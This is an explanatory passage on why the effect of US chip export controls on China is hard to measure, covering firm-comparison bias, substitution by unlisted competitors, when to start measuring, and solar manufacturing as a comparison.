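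Nobody can observe how China would have fared without controls. Governments also target firms because they are already important or fast-growing, so listed firms differ from unlisted ones even before they are listed.

Comparing listed firms with unlisted ones can also overstate the loss, because the control affects both. Suppose a listed firm's sales fall from 100 to 50, and an unlisted competitor wins 30 of the lost sales, rising from 100 to 130. Comparing the two firms gives a loss of 80, but the country has lost only 20. A listed firm may also move work to a new company under another name, which Albertson and colleagues could not track systematically. So a control can badly hurt the firms it targets but do much less damage to the country's abilities.

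It is also unclear when to start measuring the effects of the controls. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* argues that the decisive moment for China's leaders was April 2018, when the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE, rather than October 2022. A study that starts in 2022 would therefore miss several years of China's response. The Chinese government had also been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, so it is hard to attribute everything that followed to American controls.

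Solar manufacturing is a rough comparison for chipmaking. The United States put no export controls on the equipment for making silicon solar cells, yet China now dominates the production of both the cells and the equipment, as CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out. China did not need an American ban as a reason to replace foreign suppliers. CSIS thinks China has progressed more slowly in chipmaking tools mainly because they are much more complex. If so, both sides of the argument probably overstate what controls do, because China would have tried to build its own chipmaking tools without them and would still have found it difficult.
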